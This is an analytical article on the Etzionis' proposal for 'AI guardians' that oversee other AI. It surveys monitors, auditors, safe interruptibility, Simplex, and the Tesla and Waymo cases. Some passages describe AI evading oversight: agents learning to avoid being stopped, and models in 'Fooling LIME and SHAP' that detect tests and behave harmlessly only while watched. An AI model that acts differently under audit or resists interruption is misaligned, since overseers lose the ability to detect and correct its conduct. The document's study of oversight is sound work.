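# AI Guardians: Amitai and Oren Etzioni's proposal for AI that oversees other AI

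## What the Etzionis proposed and why

AI Guardians are AI systems that check whether other AI systems follow the law, their makers' guidelines or their users' values, and correct them when they do not. The name comes from Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who at the time headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. In September 2016 they published *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a short opinion article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They used the term "operational AI" for systems that do first-line work, such as driving a car or granting loans, and proposed guardians as a second layer above them. The Etzionis called for research in the article but did not build a guardian or run any experiments.

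The Etzionis made nearly the same core argument in several companion papers. One from earlier in 2016 describes what they called AI-assisted ethics, in which programs pass a person's values on to that person's machines. *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), published in a law journal, covers courts, police and liability. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Etzionis argue that machines are tools and need no moral sense of their own, since law and their owners' choices can guide them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017) extends the idea of guardians to autonomous weapons.

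### The argument

Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Operational systems go on learning after launch, so they may stray from the guidelines their programmers gave them.
2. They are opaque, in the sense that people cannot follow the path to a decision.
3. They make many choices without asking anyone.
4. Such systems need oversight, and human beings cannot supply it alone, least of all in real time.
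5. So at least part of the oversight must come from AI.

The usual example of an AI that learns is a driverless car. Its makers tell it to keep to the speed limit, but it detects other cars exceeding the limit and begins to speed too. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis conclude that testing and certifying such a car once before it goes on the road is not enough, because its guidance system will change after it passes the test.

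The Etzionis borrow their classification of opacity from Jenna Burrell, of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. Some systems are opaque because a company or a government keeps them secret. Others are opaque to the public because most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them. And some are opaque even to their own programmers, because of machine learning or because so many people worked on the code. An AI guardian would not help equally with all three. A contract or a court order can overcome secrecy, but a guardian that a company locks out can see no more than a human auditor could. People who lack technical knowledge can hire someone who has it. Only the third kind of opacity is also a problem for experts, so the case for AI guardians depends on it. The Etzionis seem to have recognized this, since *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*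 adds to Burrell's scheme that technical complexity also defeats experts who work without AI.

The 2016 article supports its premise about autonomy with a poor example. It says that machines may even act against their programmers' guidelines, and offers automatic emergency braking as a simple case. Drivers complain of false alarms, sudden stops that endanger other cars, and brakes that force the car straight ahead when the driver is trying to steer. But braking for a danger that isn't there is an error in carrying out the programmers' guidelines, not a departure from them. The example does show a machine acting without human approval. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* is more careful and treats autonomy as a matter of degree: a hammer has none, a basic route-finder has very little, and one that reroutes around an accident has more.

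The argument depends mostly on premise 4, the claim that people cannot do this particular kind of oversight. Without it, the argument would support oversight but not oversight by AI. A new employee, for example, also learns on the job, makes choices alone and can be hard to read, and her employer responds by assigning a human supervisor. The Etzionis give two grounds for the premise, opacity and speed. If a child runs into the target area of an autonomous weapon, they write, only an AI system can react fast enough to stop the mission.

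These reasons support quite different machines. If oversight is needed because AI systems act too fast for people, the overseer must be fast too, but it may be very simple and need not know how the weapon chose its target. An overseer meant to deal with opacity must be able to explain another system's decisions, which is far harder to build. Showing that the fast overseer is needed does not show that the explaining one is possible.

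The claim about human limits also has a strong and a mild version. The 2016 article says that "no mortal" can monitor the changes that a learning system goes through. *Keeping AI Legal* says that *unassisted* auditors, inspectors and police cannot do the work, and that guardians are the tools they lack. The mild version is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the conclusion, which is only that AI should do part of the overseeing. *Keeping AI Legal* also claims two advantages for guardians over human reviewers. The first is that they would need a tiny fraction of the time and money, which is plausible for any check that a program can do. The second is that they would be less likely to violate the privacy or trade secrets of those they review, because they have no interests of their own. This is less convincing, since a guardian's owner will have interests.

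The proposal draws on an analogy with ordinary institutions, where workers have supervisors, businesses have accountants and schoolteachers have principals. In each case a second layer sends corrections to the first, and the first can ask the second to change how it oversees. The Etzionis think that AI researchers neglected this structure because many shared the early internet's ideal of a flat community without rulers, which John Perry Barlow expressed in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". The analogy is a good argument for having a second layer, but it doesn't support making that layer AI, because every overseer in it is a person, and a principal who wonders about a teacher's decision can ask her why she made it.

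### The kinds of guardian

The Etzionis sort guardians by task, but timing matters as much, because preventing a harm is a different problem from reviewing it afterwards. The Etzionis call both "oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two for AI supervision in general. It uses "control" for supervision before or during operation that aims to prevent failures, and "oversight" for supervision afterwards, or at the level of policy, that aims to detect failures, remedy them or discourage future ones.

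The *monitor* runs alongside an operational system and checks its conduct as it happens. In the article's example, a monitor in a driverless car makes sure that the car's learning does not lead it to break the law. An *ethics bot*, which infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and instructs that person's machines to follow them, also belongs in this category, though it guides the machines more than it checks them.

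An *auditor* reviews whether decisions were proper. The article's example is APACHE, a system that helps hospitals determine treatment for patients in intensive care. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had pointed out that a doctor who is officially free to disagree with such a system may find it hard to do so where patients readily sue. Hospitals will therefore want the decisions audited, and according to the Etzionis only an AI could do this. *Keeping AI Legal* adds the example of financial planning software that steers users towards investments in which its developers have a stake.

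An *interrogator* also examines past behavior, but its purpose is to find out why a system acted as it did and whether a person intended it. Suppose a company buys several hundred drones and a series of drones from the same maker crashes. The cause could be sabotage by workers who oppose drones, a badly designed airframe, or a fault in the software that controls the drones. The article says that no human could give a definitive answer, which is an overstatement. Human investigators routinely look into sabotage and faulty design, so only the question about the software calls for the new tool.

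The *enforcer* acts on a breach. If hackers keep getting into a military contractor's computers, an enforcer warns the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance. The enforcer doesn't fit neatly on either side of the timing distinction, since it responds to past breaches in order to prevent more. It is also unusual among the guardians because it disciplines a company, and the contractor in the example need not be running any operational AI.

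The Etzionis use these labels loosely. In discussing interrogators, they mention Twitter's statement that the 125,000 accounts it had deleted were all linked to the Islamic State, and say that a board or an outside group wishing to verify such a claim would need a "monitoring" system. By their own definitions, that is an auditor's work. They are clearer about who would use guardians: makers and owners would use some, such as the monitor in the car, and courts and law enforcement would use others, for instance to settle who or what is liable for an accident.

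### Why the guardians should be neither strong nor especially clever

The Etzionis do not want guardians to be "strong", by which they mean strict, powerful or rigid. They argue that operational systems need latitude because learning systems are meant to act on what they have learned, and tight control would stifle that and hold back the development of better systems. A guardian should therefore leave most decisions alone and step in when a system strays too far from its guidelines, breaks the law or violates ethical norms. The Etzionis do not settle how far is too far, and the enforcer's power to suspend a clearance is hard to reconcile with the generally limited role they give guardians.

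The Etzionis also argue that a guardian does not have to be smarter than the system it guards, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. Their example is a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the wiring and appliances it protects. It is still quite reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency.

The circuit breaker is a good example, partly because it is easy to see why it works. It cuts the supply when the current exceeds a fixed limit. It doesn't have to identify which appliance caused the surge, and no appliance can mislead it. A monitor that compares a car's speed with the legal limit comes close to this. An interrogator that must establish whether somebody intended a drone to crash does not, because there is no single number to read. In *Keeping AI Legal*, however, the Etzionis write that guardians will have to become smarter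 as operational programs improve. The two statements can both be true if they concern different guardians, but the Etzionis never say which guardians can stay simple.

### Three routes, and an early attempt at one of them

The 2016 article lists three ways for researchers to begin. They can formalise laws and values so that a program can apply them. They can collect ethical and legal dilemmas, label each with the desired outcome, and train learning algorithms on these examples. Or they can build off switches into AI systems, following work on "safely interruptible agents" in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. A program that receives less reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped, so the training has to keep interruptions from shaping what it learns.

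People can read a checker built from formal rules. A guardian trained on labelled dilemmas is itself a trained system, so it may be as opaque as the system it checks. With an off switch, a person still has to decide when to use it.

The Etzionis already had a model for the formal route in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which Oren Etzioni had co-written 22 years earlier. Weld and Etzioni asked how a program could obey the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not injure people, even under orders. Their agents were planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal. In one of their scenarios, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steam roller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

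They defined two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition C that no action may make false. Write W₀ for the state of the world at the start, Wⱼ for the state after the j-th action, and Cθ for the condition applied to some particular thing, such as one file. A plan then satisfies dont-disturb(C) when

if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ, for every step j and every θ.

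The agent must not cause *new* violations, but it need not repair existing ones. If the condition is that all of a certain user's files are protected from reading, and one of them was already readable, the agent may leave it readable. Dont-disturb constraints override the agent's goal. "Restore" constraints are weaker, because they have to hold only at the end of the plan, in Wₙ, and do not apply where the goal requires Cθ to be false.

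Suppose a user orders a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, under a dont-disturb constraint that every file must either be on backup tape or still exist on the disk. The planner considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a paper. Before adding it to the plan, the planner compares the command's effect with the constraint and computes when the two clash, which is exactly when the paper is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give it four possible repairs:

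- *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. It was not, because the paper exists.
- *Confront* it, if the harmful effect depends on a condition that the planner can make false. `rm` deletes unconditionally, so this fails too.
- *Evade* it, by adding a step that copies the paper to tape.
- *Refuse* the command, and look for another way to free space.

So the agent archives the paper or leaves it alone. If deleting valuable files were the only way to obey, it would refuse the order. The test takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint.

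A restore constraint is less strict. For example, an agent that must search through old mail may have to decompress the files first. It plans the search without considering the constraint, then adds steps to compress the files again. If one of those steps proves impossible, the agent drops it and continues.

This formalises a small part of harm, but only under strong assumptions. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. The planner can reject `rm paper.tex` because the plan and its effects can be inspected. The Etzionis' later argument starts from systems that cannot be inspected this way. The constraints are also part of the planner, so no separate program oversees it. In 1994, Weld and Etzioni were shrewder than their successors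 in considering agents that would also stop people from harming themselves, and in guessing that users would find such vigilance "extremely annoying".

### Two designs with a separate checker

Others had built the second layer before 2016. By 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots, running in a simulator. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and every proposal to use lethal force must pass through it.

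The governor first turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as that the robot has identified the target, or that the target is near a cultural landmark. It then compares these with two sets of rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and can be changed only with two people's permission, while the obligations come from the orders for the particular mission. The governor permits force only if no prohibition applies *and* at least one obligation does. Otherwise it suppresses the action and reports which rule blocked it. When force is permissible, a further step looks for the weapon and firing position that will do the least collateral damage. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* the Etzionis ask for something very similar, a guardian that keeps autonomous weapons away from mosques, schools and dams. The governor will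 apply its rules to the wrong person if the robot misidentifies a target, so the design depends on the robot being able to tell a combatant from a civilian. Arkin's group openly acknowledged this large assumption.

The Simplex architecture, which comes from control engineering, avoids some of this trouble. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the machine, while a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. Yang, Islam and colleagues explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the key step is to find the "recoverable region",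 the set of states from which the baseline controller can guarantee recovery. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated primary flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747.

This precedent gives the circuit-breaker claim its best support. The switch checks only whether the machine could still recover after the advanced controller's command, not whether the command was a good one or how the controller arrived at it, so the controller can be completely opaque. The design requires someone to define, in measurable terms, where safety ends and to provide a fallback that works from there. Engineers can do this for many physical systems, but it is much less obvious what the recoverable region would be for a program that advises on intensive care,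 or what simple controller would take over from it.

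## The driverless car: one guardian for the law, another for the owner's values

A driverless car must stop at a stop sign, but its owner may decide whether it stops for a hitchhiker. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, the Etzionis base their account of machine ethics on this difference. Societies settle some moral questions collectively, through legislatures and courts, and enforce the answers with fines, towing and jail. They leave other questions to each person, such as whether to help a stranded motorist or pay more for cleaner fuel, and rely only on praise or shame. The Etzionis think that people who want to teach machines ethics overlook how much the law has already settled. A car does not need to work out whether speeding is wrong, for example, because the law decides that for both the car and its owner.

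The monitor handles questions the law has settled, and the ethics bot handles those left to the owner. Often both are involved in the same decision. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians in many situations, but considerate drivers leave more room than it requires, so the Etzionis would let the ethics bot decide how close to the legal minimum the car comes.

Neither guardian covers the "trolley problem", in which a car that cannot stop in time has to hit one party or another. The Etzionis consider it a poor guide to design because such cases are rare, and cite the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. They would have the car choose at random whom to harm and let no-fault insurance compensate the victims. This avoids ranking lives, but it makes the car as likely to hit a group of five pedestrians as a single one.

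### Who makes the cars speed?

The Etzionis' usual example of an AI that needs a monitor is a car that learns to speed from other drivers. *Keeping AI Legal* supports this with a footnote to a 2014 BBC news report, *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*. But Google had programmed those cars to go up to 10 mph over the limit when the traffic around them was speeding, so they had not learned to do it from other drivers. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, explained that driving more slowly than everyone else could be dangerous.

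Their other example is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the highway. In Issues in Science and Technology, the Etzionis point out that the Tesla was going nine miles an hour over the limit, and say that an oversight system would prevent this. The car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, but the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had set the cruise control to that speed less than two minutes before the crash. NHTSA (2018), the federal road-safety regulator, adds that he had started at 65 mph and raised the speed three times. Tesla's software would have let him go as fast as 90 mph on that road.

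Google's engineers chose speeding in one case and the driver chose it in the other, so neither car learned to speed. This is awkward for the proposal in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, under which makers and users would install the monitors against speeding. A monitor that Google supplied in 2014 would presumably have allowed the extra 10 mph. Somebody with no wish to speed, such as a regulator, would have to set the limit.

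A car's software changes after it passes a test, as the Etzionis claim, but apparently through discrete updates that the company releases. When Waymo, the robotaxi firm that grew out of Google's project, recalls its cars, it identifies the fault by software version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on collisions with gates and chains, covers all software before the release of 7 November 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on school buses, covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November. Tesla likewise changed Autopilot after the Florida crash with a single update to the whole fleet.

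These descriptions would make little sense if every car were rewriting its own driving rules on the road. The cars may still learn from traffic, since a company can train its next release on what the fleet has recorded, but a tester can examine each release before it reaches the cars. The Etzionis are right that certifying a car once is not enough, though the obvious remedy is to certify it again. A monitor is still useful if the tests miss something.

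### What a monitor can check

A speed limit is easy to check. A safe following distance is harder, because it depends on what both cars do next, but engineers can still write a formula for it. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For one car following another, the minimum gap is

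d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After responding, it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The hardest the front car might brake is b_max.

The formula describes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for ρ seconds before it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before responding, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car travels while stopping. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

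d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres,

which is about two seconds' driving.

A monitor needs only the two speeds and the gap to apply this rule, so it can be nearly as simple as a circuit breaker. But people still have to choose the constants, which greatly affect the minimum gap. If engineers can count on the rear car to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum falls to about 12.8 metres.

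The formula also shows how the two guardians could share a decision. Tesla already let owners set how far their car stays behind the next one. An ethics bot could do this for a cautious owner, choosing 50 metres where the monitor's minimum is 40.4, but it could not choose a distance below that minimum, such as 30 metres.

Other rules need judgement. *Keeping AI Legal* mentions a California policeman who stopped a Google car for going so slowly that it held up traffic. Whether a car is going too slowly depends on the road, the traffic and the reason for its speed. A monitor that checked only the speed limit would have found nothing wrong.

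Tesla set another such rule in its manual, which reserved automatic steering for a "fully attentive driver". Autopilot could not measure attention, so it measured force on the steering wheel, and the weight of the driver's hands was enough to pass the check. On the Florida trip, according to the NTSB, Autopilot ran for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded six chimes, but he could restart the warning sequence by touching the wheel. The check worked as Tesla designed it but still let him stop paying attention for minutes at a time.

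A monitor also needs accurate measurements. The NTSB found no record that the Tesla had detected the truck, and the car neither braked nor sounded a collision warning. A monitor that used the same sensor data would have had nothing to react to.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis kept breaking this simple rule. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), they sometimes slowed down or stopped for a bus and then drove on.

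People outside the company did much of the detecting. Waymo stated in its recall report that field monitoring identified an incident on 22 September, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the form that opened the regulator's investigation in October, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. An incident in Atlanta led Austin's school district to review footage from its own buses, and the district found 20 violations since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*.

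The district was acting as an auditor, and it did not need AI to read Waymo's software because anyone who watched the videos could see that the cars were breaking the law. This counts against the Etzionis' stronger claim that no human can determine whether a learning system is behaving legally. To find the cause, however, Waymo needed access to its own software. The footage also came too late to stop any of the cars, and only an onboard monitor could have stopped them.

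Waymo updated its cars on 17 November and said it believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The violations continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January. Later in 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

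One of the later violations involved a human overseer. A preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The assistant's real-time oversight turned a correct decision into a violation. The incident supports the Etzionis' view that people are poorly suited to such work, though one wrong answer is little evidence of how often remote assistants are right.

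### When the passenger disagrees

The Etzionis discuss a different kind of human intervention in *Keeping AI Legal*: letting passengers override the car. Without an override, a car would drive past people trapped in a burning vehicle by the roadside, even if its passengers wanted to help. Passengers might also want to slow down for the scenery or speed to a hospital. Opponents reply that drunk or angry people would abuse an override. They add that driverless cars could become much safer by coordinating their movements, and would lose this benefit if individuals could opt out at will.

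The Etzionis lean towards letting people override a driverless car. They argue that free societies rarely stop people from modifying what they own, and prefer to punish misuse afterwards. As a compromise, they propose a program that lets passengers override the car, but steers to the side of the road and stops if they then do something dangerous. The program would have to assess each override and overrule some of them, which the Etzionis concede the AI of 2016 might not have been able to do.

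Tesla's update after the Florida crash included a much cruder check on people. A driver who drew warnings on three separate occasions lost automatic steering for an hour, or until he restarted the car. That check only had to count warnings, whereas the Etzionis' program would have to recognise dangerous driving and sometimes excuse it, because they also want people to be able to make a car speed when a passenger is seriously ill. A passenger rushing to hospital and one who is showing off may both want to do 90 mph, so the program would need to know who was ill or rely on what the passengers said. Exceptions for emergencies mean that judgement is needed even to enforce speed limits, which seemed the clearest example of a matter settled by law.

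### How an ethics bot would work

Before proposing ethics bots, the Etzionis reject two simpler ways of giving a car its values. The first is to poll the community. People may agree that the environment deserves protection but disagree about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. Their answers also change with the wording and order of the questions and with who asks them. The second is to give each owner a menu of options. But most people won't use it. Studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology show that the majority keep the default setting, even when the choice is a simple yes or no. A car is also only one of many smart devices that would need instructions.

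An ethics bot would instead analyse thousands of records of the owner's behaviour, taken from the public internet and the owner's computers and devices, much as advertisers do to predict what someone will buy. In the Etzionis' example, the owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, gives to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot infers that she values the environment highly, and instructs her car to use cleaner fuel, run the air conditioning only when it is hot, and turn off the engine at stops. The same profile could guide her other machines, such as a program that manages her investments.

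The Etzionis say that a simple ethics bot already exists in the Nest thermostat, which more than a million people had used. It records for a week how warm a household likes its home, then keeps to that temperature, and it uses a motion sensor to save energy when nobody is in. The thermostat's problem is much easier than the car's, because it has a week of direct evidence about the one thing it controls, and somebody will change the temperature if it is wrong. A car that has to decide whether to stop for a stranded motorist may have no earlier case to learn from.

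The Etzionis make a similar point against the idea that a car could learn ethics by observing its driver. They write that choices about whom to injure are so rare and varied that the car would have to follow a person for several lifetimes. An ethics bot has far more data, but little of it is about driving. It can succeed only if paper cups and donations are good evidence of how a person wants her car to behave. The Etzionis assume they are because they think people bring the same basic values to different pursuits, but they do not test the assumption. They call ethics bots a research agenda and admit that even programs for recommending films and books are still works in progress.

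### Whether behaviour reveals values

People do things for many reasons besides their values. Someone who cares about the climate may still buy the cheapest fuel, or not buy a Prius, because they are short of money. The Etzionis argue that asking people about their values is less reliable than observing their behaviour, because what people say about themselves often doesn't match what they do. A man may claim to go to church regularly when records show that he was usually playing golf. That is a good reason to distrust his account, but it doesn't mean that every purchase is a moral choice. A bot might allow for income by comparing a person with others who earn about the same, though the Etzionis don't suggest this.

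People may also hold one value for everybody and another for themselves. In a 2016 experiment that the Etzionis cite, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that most respondents wanted other people's driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but wanted their own car to put its occupants first. The Etzionis conclude that carmakers should not follow public opinion. The result is also a problem for the ethics bot, which would probably learn only the selfish preference, because people act on that one when they choose a car.

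A bot may also entrench habits that its owner wants to change. A person who regrets giving little to charity still has a record of giving little. The Etzionis reply that owners can correct the bot and even learn from it. A man who discovers that he has given less than he thought can tell his financial program to give more. He can also tell his car in advance to ignore him if he tries to act on road rage, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. These are good answers for people who examine their profile, but the Etzionis designed the bot for people who will not work through a menu, and such people may not check a profile either. Once the bot is running their machines, some of the behaviour on record will also be the bot's rather than theirs.

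By contrast, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed a "Socratic assistant" that questions a person's moral reasoning in conversation and leaves the decision to them. It deals better with the man who wants to change, because he can explain what he regrets. But it also requires the effort that the Etzionis were trying to spare him.

The most damaging objection comes from *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* itself. The Etzionis reject the suggestion that cars could learn from millions of drivers, arguing that observing people teaches machines "what is common" and not what is ethical. A car that copied the traffic around it in Austin on 12 January would have passed the school bus. It is not obvious why a bot that studies one person would do better.

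The Etzionis answer that the bot makes choices only where the law leaves people free, and that society leaves them free because it has decided, "rightly or wrongly", that these choices do no significant harm. An owner who always speeds through school zones will not get a car that does so, because the law doesn't leave that choice to him. This is a strong reply if the monitor works, but it only limits the damage a bot can do. It doesn't show that the bot has found the owner's values and not just his habits. The remaining choices can also harm other people. One example in the 2016 article is whether a car that passes an accident should wake the passenger asleep in the back seat. If the owner has never stopped at an accident before, the bot will presumably not wake him.

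## The lending program and the job advertisement: finding out whether software discriminates

The videos from Austin's school buses were enough to show that Waymo's cars had broken the law. Discrimination by a loan program is harder to see, because each refusal may look reasonable and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants.

In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni imagine a bank that has let an AI program decide on loans for three years. When the bank chose the program, it stipulated that the software must not use race or any proxy for race, such as zip code. Black applicants sue, showing that the program refused some of them even though their credit scores were at least as good as those of white applicants it accepted. The court finds that the program discriminated, but must still decide whether the bank intended this, because the law generally punishes deliberate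 offences more harshly. Either the bank secretly told the programmers to use race, or the program picked up the pattern from its data.

The Etzionis say that an expert witness could not settle this. She would probably tell the court that no human can read an AI program and separate what the programmers did from what the program did by itself. She also could not trace the steps behind a decision, because the program keeps no record of them. The court therefore needs an interrogator.

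The Etzionis give up on the expert too early. She could check whether race was among the program's inputs without following its calculations, and the court could question the programmers and read their instructions. In their innocent explanation, the Etzionis suggest that the program learned to use race as a surrogate for class, education and geography, but it could do that only if someone had given it data on race, which the bank had forbidden. A program without that data would be more likely to use other facts as surrogates for race. The hard case is a bank that deliberately uses a proxy for race and leaves no record of its reasons.

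Intent may also matter less than the Etzionis suggest. They cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision, to show that intent matters, but the court held in that case that an employer's requirements could be illegal even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers disagree about how far the same rule covers lending. Where it does, a court can hold a bank liable without an interrogator.

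In the thought experiment, the Etzionis do not separate detecting a disparity, finding its cause and correcting it. These jobs differ greatly in difficulty, and one guardian does not have to do them all.

### Detecting a disparity

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* cites a study of Google's job advertisements as a reason to build interrogators. In the study, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta used their tool AdFisher to open 1,000 fresh browsers and randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to male in half of them and female in the rest. Every simulated user visited the same job websites and then a news site, where AdFisher recorded Google's ads. Ads from a career-coaching service, which promised executive jobs paying over $200,000, appeared 1,852 times for the simulated men and 318 times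 for the simulated women.

Random assignment makes this convincing because the two groups of browsers differed systematically only in their gender setting. To rule out chance, AdFisher trained a simple classifier to guess a browser's gender setting from the ads it received, then tested it on browsers it had not been trained on. The classifier guessed correctly far too often for luck to explain.

The researchers could not say who was responsible. They controlled what went into Google's system and saw what came out, but could not see what happened in between. The coaching service may have asked Google to show its ad to men. Other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, leaving less room for the service's ad. Or Google's software may have learned from earlier clicks that men were more likely to respond. Google replied that nobody had discriminated intentionally and that advertisers' preferences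 explained the result. The Etzionis say that verifying a claim like this would require an AI system. But a person with a court order could read Google's records, which would presumably show whether the service had asked for its ad to be shown to men.

AdFisher is close to what the Etzionis were asking for, a program that checks another program and finds something people would struggle to find by hand. It did this without reading Google's code. Its result concerns one advertiser and browsers with almost no history, so it is weak evidence of what real women saw. The bank's lending program would be easier to check in one way, because the bank has a file on every decision. But the checker would need the applicants' race, which a bank that keeps race out of its program may never have recorded.

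### Finding the cause

In another of the Etzionis' examples, a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan. An interrogator would find out whether the program had used data obtained illegally from a hospital, or had inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig, soap and vitamin supplements. A bank that logs where its data came from could answer much of this question. It is harder to find out which facts affected the decision.

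If the program is a language model, an interrogator could ask for its reasons, but Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks give grounds for distrusting the answer in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models screen job applicants, and varied the details that suggested race or gender. When the instructions included realistic context, such as a description of the company or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Even a clue as slight as a candidate's college could produce the bias, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. This bias ran in the opposite direction to the bank's, but an interrogator who relied on the models' explanations would still miss it.

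Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing similar applications, much as AdFisher compared browsers. They also greatly reduced it by finding and neutralising the patterns inside the models that represented race and gender. This supports the Etzionis' hope that software can examine other software from the inside, though such an examination still doesn't show whether anyone intended the bias.

Other tools, such as LIME, explain a program by making many altered copies of an application and testing which changes affect the decision. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that defeat such tools. Many of the altered copies look unlike any real applicant, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack's programs discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected a test. A bank could do the same, so this kind of interrogator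 is least reliable when the discrimination is deliberate.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues instead proposed building systems that leave evidence. Before deciding on any loans, the bank would publish a cryptographic "commitment" to its program. Like a sealed envelope, this hides the program from outsiders but prevents the bank from later swapping it for another. The bank would make similar commitments to each applicant's data and to the decision, and add a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets outsiders confirm that the committed program gives that decision for that data, without seeing the program or the data. If an applicant sued, the court could order the bank to reveal the contents of the commitments.

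An expert could then rerun the same program on the original applications, changing one fact at a time. The Etzionis are right that computers do not normally list every calculation they make, but an expert who can repeat the calculations does not need a list. The scheme proves only that the bank applied the same program to everybody, so a program that discriminates consistently would pass. Kroll and colleagues treat discrimination as a separate problem. The bank would also have to start keeping records before anyone complained, and make a new commitment whenever the program changed.

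### Correcting a disparity: Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, has had to correct a disparity although no one had first established its cause. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government sued in June 2022. It alleged that the algorithms that chose which users received housing ads relied partly on characteristics the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. In a settlement that month, Meta agreed to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System, to reduce such disparities.

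Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers designed it:

1. The advertiser's targeting defines an eligible audience. Meta works out how the ads that this audience saw recently, from all advertisers, divided between men and women and between racial groups. This gives each group's eligible share.
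2. Once the housing ad is running, Meta counts its impressions, meaning the number of times it appears to users, and works out each group's delivered share. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census statistics, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
3. Meta compares the two sets of shares.
4. Whenever the ad competes in an auction for a place on someone's screen, a controller decides whether to help it. The controller receives the latest comparison and a numerical summary of the user's activity, which leaves out race and sex. One neural network votes on the basis of sex and another on the basis of race, and the ad gets help only if both vote for it.
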